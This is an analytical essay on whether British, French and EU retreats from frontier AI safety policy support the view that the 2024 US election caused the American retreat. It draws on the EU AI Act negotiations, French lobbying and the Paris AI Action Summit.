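# What British, French and European Union retreats on AI safety rules show about the US election explanation

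## The US election explanation and how events abroad can test it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. In 2023 and 2024 governments began to treat it as a distinct safety problem. They held two summits, Britain and the United States set up state institutes to test the models, and the European Union wrote duties for developers into law. By early 2025 much of that interest had faded. In his first week back in office, Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety. Britain delayed a promised bill on frontier models, and leaders in Paris and Brussels talked more about investment than about danger.

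The US election explanation holds that the 2024 election, and the coalition of technology investors and executives around Trump, caused the retreat from frontier AI safety policy. But Britain, France and the EU, whose governments American voters did not choose, also turned toward competitiveness. If they did so for their own reasons, the election looks less necessary as a cause. If they did so because the US government pressured them, their retreats are further effects of the election and don't count against the explanation.

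### The explanation and its American evidence

The coalition formed before the vote. Fast Company's *How Biden’s AI policies pushed some Silicon Valley bigwigs toward Trump* reported pledges of support from Elon Musk and the investors Marc Andreessen and Joe Lonsdale, while Trump promised AI companies a hands-off approach. After the vote, members of the coalition got government posts. Goldman (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, gives one of the plainest versions of the explanation. She describes a group of "accelerationists", people who want AI built and deployed as fast as possible, led in Washington by David Sacks, an investor and podcast host whom Trump made his adviser on AI and crypto. In her telling, their outlook almost entirely displaced that of the people who had worked on AI under Biden, both the policy experts concerned with fairness and the researchers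 who feared for human survival.

Leicht's *The Devil You Know* suggests why a president with a populist base would leave AI policy to a handful of investors. The technology right brings few votes, so in return for its support it can mostly ask for policies that few other people care about. Winning on a more visible issue would mean fighting a larger group. In late 2024, frontier AI safety was plausibly obscure enough to avoid such a fight.

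The official record is short. On 20 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked Biden's order of October 2023 on safe and trustworthy AI; the text is in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Three days later came Executive Order 14179, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made American "dominance" in AI the aim of policy, gave Sacks and two other senior officials 180 days to produce an action plan, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever they had done under Biden's order that stood in the way. A fact sheet of the same day, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), presented the repeal as a promise kept, which ties it to the campaign. (The fact sheet credits the repeal to the order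 of 23 January. The order of 20 January had already done it.)

The order of 23 January is better evidence about the coalition than the repeal of Biden's AI order. Biden's order was one of 78 items on a first-day list that also covered climate, border and diversity policy, so its repeal may show little more than a new president undoing his predecessor's work. The 23 January order, by contrast, gave one of the coalition's own people a leading part in what came next.

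The coalition is also distinct from Trump's party. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a rift between technology libertarians such as Musk and Andreessen and nationalist populists such as Steve Bannon. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Sacks, who had by then left his post, campaigned against a planned AI order, and that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg phoned Trump to oppose it, although much of Trump's base favours regulation. If that is right, Trump might have regulated more without these men, and the explanation needs both the election and the coalition.

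A rival explanation, also domestic, is that the election sped up and hardened a change already under way in the United States. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) dates the habit of treating AI as a race between nations to 2022, two years before the election, and argues that this habit holds back regulation at home and reduces international efforts to statements of principle. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes how regulation came to look like an obstacle, citing an October 2024 speech by Biden's national security adviser, and calls that idea the headline message under Trump.

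### The starting point abroad

Measuring a retreat requires knowing what governments had promised. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023) lists the United States and China among those that agreed to the summit's declaration. The declaration recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", as quoted by the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta and Musk's xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks saying which risks they would find intolerable. According to the UK government, they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the level they had called intolerable. These commitments were voluntary (UK and Republic of Korea governments,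 *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Twenty-seven governments made a looser commitment to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*.

The EU AI Act, which became law in the summer of 2024, was the only legally binding part of this. It bans a few uses of AI and sets tiered rules for others. Its high-risk rules cover AI in sensitive settings such as hiring, credit and policing. Its general-purpose AI rules cover developers of broadly capable models, with extra safety duties for models that pose systemic risk. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A code of practice describes how these developers can comply. The code was still in draft in early 2025, when *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*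 (2025) predicted that it would become a central reference point for companies and regulators.

Before the American election, the world had one declaration, one set of voluntary promises, one statute whose main duties did not yet apply, and some plans. Much of what people later described as a retreat was a failure to bring in rules that had never been in force.

### What counts as a retreat

People use the word "retreat" for at least four kinds of event. A government can drop or shelve a bill, as Britain did with its promised legislation on frontier AI. It can postpone a deadline, as the EU did for its high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package in force since 27 July 2026. It can rename a body, as Britain did in February 2025 when the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, became the AI Security Institute. Its leaders can also change what they say in speeches,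 as they did around the Paris summit that month.

A retreat here means dropping, delaying or weakening an existing or promised safety rule. The shelved British bill qualifies, and it concerned frontier AI directly. The EU's postponement also qualifies, but it affects hiring software and credit scoring rather than the catastrophic risks discussed at Bletchley, so it is only indirect evidence of what Brussels thinks about frontier models. Renaming AISI, a frontier AI body, was a change of tone, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) finds that its fundamental objectives stayed the same. Speeches are also a matter of tone, though they may predict policy and sometimes substitute for it.

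Lumping these together inflates the foreign record for both sides. Someone who wants to show that the whole world turned away from AI safety rules without Trump's help can count every pro-growth speech in Europe, and so can someone who wants to show that Trump caused the turn.

### Four routes to a foreign retreat

Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, say that a policy diffuses when earlier choices in other countries systematically affect a government's decision. Their null hypothesis is that each government decides independently, and their alternatives are four mechanisms: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. They were explaining the spread of privatisation, tax cuts and democracy, but Gilardi (2016) notes that researchers can study the abandonment of a policy in the same way as its adoption. The possibilities for AI safety rules fall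 into four routes, which partly overlap with those mechanisms.

The shared-pressure account is closest to the null hypothesis. It holds that governments moved for similar reasons of their own, chiefly weak growth, a shortage of investment and competition with China. Gilardi (2012), in *Methods for the analysis of policy interdependence*, points out that policies can become similar even when countries don't influence one another, because similar problems call for similar solutions. Critch and Luke, in *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, defend a version of this account for Britain. They call the story that the government followed Trump an "undeniably convenient narrative" and attribute Britain's light-touch approach to regulation to Labour's need for economic growth.

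On the inducement account, American threats, bargaining or lobbying caused the foreign moves. Researchers who study policy diffusion call this coercion, a term they use for economic costs and benefits as well as force. Simmons and colleagues set a fairly demanding standard of proof, which requires identifying who did the coercing, showing that they wanted the policy in question, and showing how they got it. Most theories of coercion also assume that the weaker country would rather have resisted, which is hard to establish. Simmons and colleagues cite research on governments that accept loans from the International Monetary Fund because they want someone else to impose the conditions. A European minister who already wanted lighter rules might find an American tariff threat useful for the same reason.

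Anticipatory alignment means changing policy to please Washington, or to avoid a clash with it, before Washington has demanded anything. The closest concept in the literature is what Simmons and colleagues call soft coercion, where a powerful country shapes the choices of others without threatening them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests that Britain "perhaps" renamed AISI to match the language of its American allies. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, attribute Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration partly to alignment with the US and partly to an older preference for lighter rules than the EU's. Because anticipatory alignment leaves almost no written record, it is easy to allege and hard to rule out.

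In a competitive response, a government loosens its rules without being asked by Washington, because US deregulation has made strict rules more costly to keep. Simmons and colleagues explain that countries can all keep strict rules as long as their competitors do the same. Once one country loosens its rules, for whatever reason, the others begin to fear losing investment and jobs. Investors only have to believe that the looser country is the better bet. Their example is Duane Swank's study of the American corporate tax reform of 1986. Other rich countries followed it without any sign of coercion, and those with liberal market economies like America's followed most closely. The coordinated economies of northern Europe were less affected. If AI worked the same way, Britain should have responded to American deregulation more readily than, say, Germany.

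Competition over AI rules may not work the same way as competition over taxes. A company can escape a tax by investing elsewhere, but the EU's general-purpose AI rules apply to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. Gilardi describes an opposite influence, the "California effect", in which strict rules in an important market change how foreign exporters behave. Fear of losing investment could still influence a government, even where companies can't escape its rules by investing elsewhere.

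This section does not treat learning and emulation as separate routes. Learning, in the strict sense, requires evidence that a policy succeeded somewhere, and in the first weeks of 2025 American deregulation had not yet produced results. Emulation is harder to dismiss. Chang Kil Lee and David Strang, whose work Simmons and colleagues summarise, found that rich countries in the 1980s and 1990s acted on evidence that a smaller public sector helped the economy and heavily discounted evidence for a bigger one. The belief that regulation kills innovation could spread in the same way, with governments discounting the evidence against it. A government's adoption of that belief counts as shared pressure if it came before November 2024, and as an effect of the election if the government took the belief from the new administration.

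### What each route would show

The US election explanation is a claim about Washington and, in its wider form, about everywhere else. The four routes have different implications for these two claims.

If a foreign government retreated under shared pressure alone, then some retreat can happen without the election, and the wider claim is wrong for that country. This weakens the claim about Washington less, because that claim compares what happened with what would have happened if Kamala Harris had won. Axios noted the day after the vote that she had overseen the policymaking that led to Biden's order, and it is hard to imagine her repealing it in her first week. A Harris administration facing the same investors and the same fear of China might well have let some safety plans lapse, but we cannot infer from a British retreat that it would have gone as far as Trump's did.

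An induced retreat is an effect of the election, at least if a Harris administration would not have applied the same pressure, so it cannot count against the explanation. The same holds for anticipatory alignment, and for competitive response insofar as the election produced the deregulation that other countries were responding to. A foreign retreat therefore counts against the explanation only to the extent that shared pressure accounts for it, and a list of countries that also retreated proves very little.

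Governments will have had mixed motives. Tasioulas and colleagues write that a "Trump factor" of tariff threats and refusals to join multilateral efforts was nudging the EU toward the American model. That pressure may have been real but small compared with the reasons governments already had for retreating.

### Telling the routes apart

Four tests help, none of them decisive.

The most useful test is timing. A position that a government held before November 2024 cannot be an effect of the election result. But governments could see in the autumn of 2024 that Trump might win, and may have acted on that expectation, so a document from 2023 is somewhat better evidence than one from October 2024.

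The next kind of evidence is documents and testimony, such as letters, trade texts, leaked drafts and on-the-record statements by officials that Washington asked for something. These can establish the channel that Simmons and colleagues require. Their absence is evidence against inducement, but hardly any against anticipatory alignment.

Another test is which rules governments dropped. If American pressure caused the retreats, the rules that American officials and companies attacked hardest should have been dropped first. If governments kept those rules but dropped others that American officials rarely mentioned, domestic reasons seem more likely.

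The last test is whether a government reverses its retreat. If it returns to frontier safety while the same US administration is still in office and still objecting, the constraint it was under could be broken. This is the weakest of the four tests, because new dangers can make inaction more harmful until a government defies pressure it had earlier given in to.

An example with illustrative figures shows how much these kinds of evidence can differ in strength. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing some evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. In the example, a government has delayed an AI safety rule, and two hypotheses start with even odds. The first is that the delay was an effect of the US election, by any of the three routes that run through it. The second is that shared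 pressure alone produced the delay.

The first piece of evidence is that the delay came after November 2024. This timing might have a probability of 0.8 if the election caused the delay. If shared pressure caused it, the probability should still be high, say 0.6, because there was little to delay before then. The AI Act had become law only that summer, and the British government that promised a frontier bill took office in July. The ratio is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3, so the timing is weak evidence, raising the probability that the election was responsible only from 50% to 57%.

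Suppose that papers from before the election show the same government already trying to weaken the same rule. That is fairly likely if the government had its own reasons (0.6) and unlikely if the election moved it (0.15), a ratio of 4 to 1 for shared pressure. If this evidence and the timing of the delay are independent under each hypothesis, together they give odds of 3 to 1 for shared pressure, and the probability that the election was responsible falls to 25%. The result depends on how specific the papers are. A general speech about wanting growth would be nearly as probable under either hypothesis, because most governments say they want growth in most years.

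Multiplying the ratios from Britain, France and the EU is valid only if the three cases are independent. If each supplied evidence at 4 to 1, the combined ratio would then be 64 to 1. The possibility that such cases are not independent is known as Galton's problem. Gilardi recounts that Francis Galton raised it at an anthropology conference in 1889, in response to a comparison of customs across societies. Galton argued that the customs might all have come from a single original, in which case the speaker had only one independent observation. Braun and Gilardi (2006) remark that political scientists long treated the problem as an annoyance before they began to study the influence between countries for its own sake.

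The European retreats could easily have influenced one another. France helps to make EU law, so a French objection and a softer European rule may be a single event counted twice, and Britain competes with both for the same investment. If all three moves trace back to one original, the 64 to 1 ratio falls to 4 to 1. For small numbers of cases, Gilardi recommends process tracing, which means following each decision step by step to see who influenced whom. If a retreat was copied, the cause of the original matters. A British decision that copied a French one from 2023 would not be a result of the American election, but if France had acted on an American demand, the election would also have influenced every government that copied France.

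## France's opposition to binding rules before the US election

France opposed binding rules on frontier AI a year before the 2024 US election. In November 2023, the EU's institutions were in the last weeks of negotiating the AI Act. The European Parliament wanted the Act to impose duties on developers of foundation models, the large models that other companies adapt to many tasks (the Act calls them general-purpose AI models). France, Germany and Italy tried to keep those duties out.

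### The paper of November 2023

The three governments set out their position in a short joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They accepted that the EU should have a law on AI, but argued that it should regulate how people use AI systems, not the models, because the risks lie in the uses rather than in the technology itself.

The governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Each developer would have to make available a model card, a document describing what the model can do and where it fails. The card might give the number of parameters, the intended uses, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, but if developers repeatedly broke the transparency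 requirements without correcting the breaches, the EU could create a system of penalties after an observation period and an impact assessment. The governments also rejected a "two-tier approach", in which the most powerful models would carry heavier duties than the rest.

The word "mandatory" overstates a duty that carries no penalty. Still, this was a detailed counter-proposal to one part of one law. The governments said they wanted European companies to be able to emerge in a "global race". The paper names neither the United States nor China.

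The three countries' position prevented progress on foundation models when negotiators from the Parliament and the member states met on 27 November, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

### Mistral and Cédric O

The French company with the most at stake was Mistral, which develops language models and launched in early 2023. Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025) traces its origins to the summer of 2022, when the entrepreneur Samuelian-Werve began warning scientists and investors that Europe would miss out on AI as it had on the internet. Cédric O, Macron's minister for digital policy until 2022, was an early shareholder. By November 2023 he was leading Mistral's lobbying, Fortune (2023) reported.

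Critics of the French position thought O was largely responsible for it. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* gives him a key role in pushing the government to oppose rules on foundation models. A centrist senator, Catherine Morin-Desailly, made much the same accusation in parliament, according to PYMNTS. The government's arguments did match Mistral's. In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced that November, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared a foundation model to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, he said, and governments ban the malware rather than regulate the language. The joint paper rests on the same distinction between a technology and its uses.

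That resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks. The three governments could point out that regulating uses was already the principle of the AI Act, so they didn't need Mistral to suggest it. Germany also had a company to protect, the model developer Aleph Alpha. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes an October 2023 meeting between officials of the three countries and the technology industry, after which Germany's economy minister called for "innovation-friendly regulation".

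Mistral may have persuaded the French government, or the government may already have been convinced. Which is true matters less here than it would in a history of French lobbying, because either way the motive existed in France in 2023, before the US election.

### What the final Act kept

Negotiators reached a political deal on the night of 8 December 2023, and Macron criticised it three days later at an event in Toulouse. According to Računalniške novice's *Emmanuel Macron warns that the new act on artificial intelligence may hinder*, he objected to regulating faster and more strictly than Europe's main competitors, and feared that Europe would end up with rules for things it no longer invented. Those competitors were American, British and Chinese. This and other accounts suggest that his complaint was narrower than it appears in Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good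 idea’, Macron says* (2023), which makes him sound opposed to regulating AI at all.

The argument was still going on 27 December, when the German digital minister, Volker Wissing, complained that strict hurdles for large foundation models would put newcomers at a disadvantage (Akin Gump, *Germany, France, and Italy to Agree on Common Position*). France accepted the Act in early 2024. According to Neuillé's *From Safety To Action* (2025), it voted in favour after pushing for amendments that suited its own vision.

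The final Act was mostly a defeat for the three governments behind the November paper. It imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, who can be fined, and includes the separate tier for systemic risk that the governments had rejected. In April 2024 the European commissioners Šefčovič and Breton (2024) told the French National Assembly that both existing and new models would have to meet the transparency requirements.

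France got some of what it wanted. The Act's code of practice loosely resembles the codes of conduct in the paper. Models below the systemic-risk tier are exempt from the safety duties, and developers of open-source models (which anyone can download and modify) are exempt from some of the other duties. Mistral, then an open-source developer, released Mixtral 8x7B two days after the deal. The model rivalled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on many benchmarks, and Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) used the release to illustrate the deal's gaps, including the lack of mandatory basic safety standards.

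Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the three countries' front "proved largely successful". That may be fair compared with what the Parliament had wanted. But France had asked for a regime without two tiers or initial penalties, and it got neither concession.

### The AI commission's case for investment

The French government set up an expert body, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, in September 2023, shortly before the fight over foundation models peaked. The commission's report, *AI* (2024), came out in March and gives the fullest statement of the economic thinking behind French policy.

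The commission's main worry was that France would become poorer and more dependent. Investment in AI was 20 times higher in the United States than in France, and still three or four times higher after allowing for the difference in wealth. One American company held 80% of the world market for designing graphics processors, the chips used to train models, and three American companies held two-thirds of the data centre market. A ranking of the 30 most accurate foundation models included only three European developers, two of them French. The commission thought that Europe had already missed an earlier wave of technology. Wealth per person grew by 29% in the United States and 14% in France between 2001 and 2022, and the commission linked this gap to how little France had gained from digital technology.

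Its proposed remedies were mostly financial: €5 billion of public investment a year for five years, a €10 billion fund combining corporate money and public support, and a tax credit for companies that train models on computers in France. It also proposed simplifying access to health data and freeing researchers from administrative constraints.

The commission was mostly dismissive of frontier risk. It answered no when asking whether people should be afraid of AI, and it called the existential threat hypothetical and said it could not be the "alpha and omega" of policy. Yet it also said that France must be able to evaluate the most advanced systems, and it proposed a World AI Organization that would set binding standards, so it did not oppose rules in principle. It seems to have worried more about who would own the technology than about losing control of it, and it listed the concentration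 of power in a few countries and companies among the systemic risks.

The report doesn't independently confirm what Mistral had been saying. Mensch and O were both on the commission, as was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic about existential risk. But the commission had fifteen members, held hearings with about 600 people, and supplied figures that don't rely on Mistral's claims.

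The shared-pressure account may also need correcting on China, given these figures. The French commission mentions China as a country that has made AI a national priority, but when it measures how far France has fallen behind, it almost always compares France with the United States.

In *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment think tank in July 2024, Pouget (2024) argued that France had downgraded frontier risks partly to oppose the American and British approach, which treated powerful models as a security problem. By his account, the French commission read a reporting requirement in Biden's executive order as an attempt to slow foreign developers and reinforce American domination. If Pouget is right, then in mid-2024 France was moving away from frontier safety against Washington's wishes, which fits the inducement account very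 poorly.

### When France chose the "AI Action Summit"

The Paris summit of February 2025 was the third in a series that began with the AI *Safety* Summit at Bletchley. Many people saw France's title for it, the AI Action Summit, as a sign of a new era in AI policy. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), published on the summit's second day, links the policy change to "new leadership installed in both Washington and Brussels".

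The dates rule that out as an explanation of the summit's title. AFNU (2025) records that in March 2024 Macron put Anne Bouverot, who had co-chaired the AI commission, in charge of organising the summit. On 21 May 2024, a joint text from the Seoul summit, published by the UK government, referred to the "AI Action Summit to be held in France". So France had settled on the name at least five months before the election. Bouverot also used it on 25 July, when she gave the official dates and goals in an interview (Haddad, 2024, *Anne Bouverot, President Macron’s Special Envoy for AI, calls for action*).

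The agenda for France's AI Action Summit also predates the US election. Soon after the Seoul meeting, French officials told a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that safety would be only one of five topics, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. Five contact groups, one for each theme, began work that summer. The themes, listed in France Diplomatie's *AI Action Summit*, were public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (which included safety), and global governance.

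*AI and Democracy* describes a public consultation on the summit that ran from 18 September to 15 November 2024, with a summary due to reach the organisers in December. The organisers could therefore have changed the emphasis within the five themes after Trump won, but his win could not have caused them to drop safety from the title.

They may have done so because they expected him to win, which was a reasonable expectation in May 2024. But Bouverot gave a simpler explanation in an interview that Neuillé quotes. She said that safety tends to focus on the risks and holds people back, and that after two summits the organisers wanted to show that they were "not just meeting to meet". She said this well after the choice, so she may have simplified events, but her explanation agrees with what her own commission had written in March 2024. South Korea had also already taken "safety" out of the name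 of its summit and added innovation and inclusion to the programme.

### French policy after the election

On 9 February 2025, the day before the summit opened, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI over the coming years. Piquard reports in *IA : avec l’annonce de « 109 milliards d’euros d’investissements » privés* that Macron called it the French equivalent of Stargate, the data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners had presented alongside Trump in January.

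Nine months earlier, the French government's *France 2030* (2024) had advertised a much smaller sum for AI, nearly €2.5 billion. That was public money and the later figure is a total of private promises, so the two aren't comparable. But Macron's comparison with Stargate is a plain sign that the American announcement affected how he presented the French one, and it may have affected the size too.

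France was already moving in this direction before the US election. The government presented its plan of 6 February 2025, *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA*, as the continuation of a strategy that began in 2018. The national audit office gives the same chronology (Cour des comptes, 2025). It describes a first phase devoted to research, a second, announced in late 2021, that aimed mainly to spread AI through the economy, and a third that Macron announced at the summit. The first two phases came before the election, and the second already had the commercial purpose that observers noticed in Paris.

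Macron also used the summit to call for simpler rules. He had made the same basic complaint about regulation in Toulouse fourteen months earlier, when Biden was president.

France went the other way in one decision, announcing INESIA, its equivalent of the British and American AI safety institutes, on 3 February 2025, a week before the summit, as Neuillé reports. In March 2024, the French commission had asked for the capacity to evaluate advanced models, and the government had announced a programme on the subject that May. Biden had championed this kind of body, so France probably wasn't trying to please the new administration by setting one up.

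On this evidence, the US election seems to have changed the pace and promotion of French AI policy more than its direction, except in the rules on uses of AI.

### Were American companies behind it?

One could object that France's opposition did not really originate in France, because French industry was responding to American companies all along. This objection has two versions.

French firms and ministers clearly feared American competitors, and the commission's report is largely about that fear. DataEthics.eu's *How the EU became world champion in democratic regulation of artificial intelligence* says that Macron wanted voluntary rules for foundation models because the United States and Britain, home to Mistral's main competitors, had them. This looks very much like a response to competition. But Biden was president in 2023, and the competitive gap existed because Congress had never passed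 binding rules on these models. Trump inherited that gap, as Harris would have if she had won.

In the other version, American companies did some of the persuading. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) documents a campaign by large technology companies to limit the same duties on foundation models, with help from major member states. Mistral was also negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied to soften the Act, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. This sits awkwardly with Mensch's argument, which Paperjam's *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch* reports, that European regulation strengthens the American giants because they can afford to comply. If the rules helped the giants, it is a little strange that the giants worked so hard against them. (It isn't a contradiction. A rule can cost a large company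 money and still hurt its small rivals more.)

If American lobbying mattered a great deal, the French position was not "home-grown", but it was still independent of Washington, because companies did the lobbying, not the US government. Their influence in 2023 would show that American business can weaken European rules without a friendly president, which would be a problem for an explanation that depends on the election.

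### Resistance is not retreat

France's record is strong evidence that a government could oppose rules on frontier AI for its own reasons. The timing is about as clear as it could be in any case, because a document from a year before the US election records France's opposition.

France's opposition to binding rules was roughly constant from 2023 to 2025, so it can't explain why other governments changed their minds unless France persuaded them. France signed the Bletchley declaration, but it never promised a frontier AI law of its own, and it fought the European one as soon as that law threatened to cover models like Mistral's. Britain and the United States had championed frontier safety and then backed away from it.

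The election may instead have made the French view more influential. In July 2024 Pouget thought that France still had to convince other countries to resist the American and British approach, and warned that doing so might antagonise its allies. By February 2025 the United States no longer opposed the French view, and Vice President JD Vance was in Paris attacking European regulation. If so, Trump removed the main opponent of a view France already held, and a weaker form of the US election explanation still holds.

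France's record on regulating uses of AI is harder to explain as an unchanged position. In the November 2023 paper, France and its partners argued for regulating uses instead of models. After the US election, France opposed a separate EU directive on liability for harm from AI. It later supported delaying the high-risk rules, which govern the kind of sensitive uses that the paper had wanted the law to regulate. The paper also asked for lighter administrative burdens, and supporting the delay could be an extension of that request. But it was a new position on the high-risk rules, and France took it after Trump took office.

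## The Paris summit of February 2025

The AI Action Summit, which France had named and planned well before the US election, met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump's inauguration. On the second day Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation, and about 60 governments signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. This sequence does not show that Vance caused the worldwide retreat from AI safety rules that day, or that the two refusals were its first results.

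### Vance's speech

Vance attended the summit on his first trip abroad as vice president. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he began by saying he would discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, which was the title of an earlier summit. He promised that American AI would remain the world's gold standard, be free of ideological bias, and create jobs. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry".

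He argued in part that safety rules protect the companies that already dominate a market. When a huge incumbent asks for safety regulation, he said, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. The Daily Signal (2025), a conservative outlet, quotes him as saying that not all safety concerns "go out the window", but he also said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

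When Vance turned to onerous foreign rules, he named two EU laws. He said the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, polices opinions that governments call misinformation. He also said the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, imposed legal costs that led some small firms to block European users. He didn't mention the AI Act in that part of the speech, although it was the EU's main law on the summit's subject.

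He came closest to a threat when he mentioned reports that some governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. "America cannot and will not accept that", he said, but he did not say what would happen if they went ahead. Just before this, he had invited other countries to follow the American model "if it makes sense for your nations".

With the Chinese vice-premier sitting yards away, Vance warned against the cheap technology that authoritarian regimes subsidise and export, such as CCTV and 5G equipment, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. Partnering with them, he said, meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China, as Hallam (2025) points out in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, but few listeners can have missed the reference. The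 warning was topical because a month earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a reasoning model free of charge, and shares in the American chip designer Nvidia had fallen by 17%. Vance was therefore asking Europeans to regulate American technology less strictly and to be warier of Chinese technology.

### What the declaration contained and who signed it

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) set six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, environmental sustainability, and international cooperation. The practical steps were modest. Nine countries founded a platform to support public-interest AI projects. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, recognised a need to study AI's effects on jobs, and reaffirmed an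 existing plan for a dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel at the United Nations.

The statement addressed safety in one short paragraph near the end, where the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments launched there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to "information integrity". They did not repeat Bletchley's warning about catastrophic harm or address the thresholds for severe risk that governments had discussed in Seoul. A footnote limited the statement to civil uses of AI.

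The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The countries include France, China, India and every G7 member except the United States and Britain. Climate Action gives 61 countries plus the same two bodies, while the French presidency's list omits Cambodia and includes Estonia twice. France allowed countries to sign in the hours after the summit, which may explain some of the differences.

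The US government did not immediately explain its refusal. The Jersey Evening Post's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best for British people’* mentions reports that American officials disliked words such as "inclusive" and "sustainable". According to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*, their objections were public by Monday 10 February, the day before Vance spoke. If those reports are right, the Americans may have refused because of such words rather than the declaration's few sentences on safety.

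### Britain's refusal

Britain agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it because the government felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", a spokesperson said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. When journalists asked whether Britain was following the American lead, Keir Starmer's spokesperson said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position". LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reported that Downing Street also insisted "This isn't about the US" and said the decision was about Britain's own national interest.

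The spokesperson's first answer is hard to take literally. City AM reports that on the Monday, after the American objections had become public, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that Britain was still negotiating. He called the United States an "unignorable force and one that we engage with absolutely". He may have meant American influence in general, but his department almost certainly knew that the US government disliked the text.

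The two official reasons are more convincing because they match the text of the statement. On governance, the signatories did little more than take note of discussions in other forums. They offered almost nothing on national security, but the British complaint about this is weaker than it sounds. The statement was limited to civil uses, as at earlier summits, according to a footnote, and Britain had hosted the first of those summits.

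Ministers then stuck to these reasons. Vallance (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave them to Parliament on 26 February, and Twycross (2025) repeated them almost word for word in a letter of 24 July. This consistency doesn't tell us much, since officials often reuse an approved sentence. Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, added that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" balancing opportunity with security but could not agree on every part. Britain had therefore wanted changes, and in April a Liberal Democrat peer, Baroness Kramer, asked which words the government had wanted removed. Vallance offered to write to her with the details, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Lord Vallance of Balham and Baroness Kramer* (2025). Twycross's letter three months later, to a different peer, doesn't specify any. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which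 studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

The rival reading is that Britain aligned itself with Washington. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) report speculation that it mostly wanted to side with the United States to encourage further engagement. Britain had an obvious motive, since Trump had just decided to impose steel and aluminium tariffs that would hit it. The BBC understood that London would not retaliate at once because it wanted to stay on good terms with him. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open opportunities to work closely with "our US partners".

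Labour's interest in growth, which Critch and Luke trace to the government's first months in office, is a weak explanation for Britain's refusal to sign, because France wanted growth and investment from AI at least as much and still signed.

There is also some evidence against alignment. Other close American allies, including Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand, signed, so if Washington asked its allies to refuse, it mostly failed. Britain also doesn't seem to have shared the reported American objection to the word "sustainable". According to Clark, it signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability, cybersecurity and the effect of AI on the workforce.

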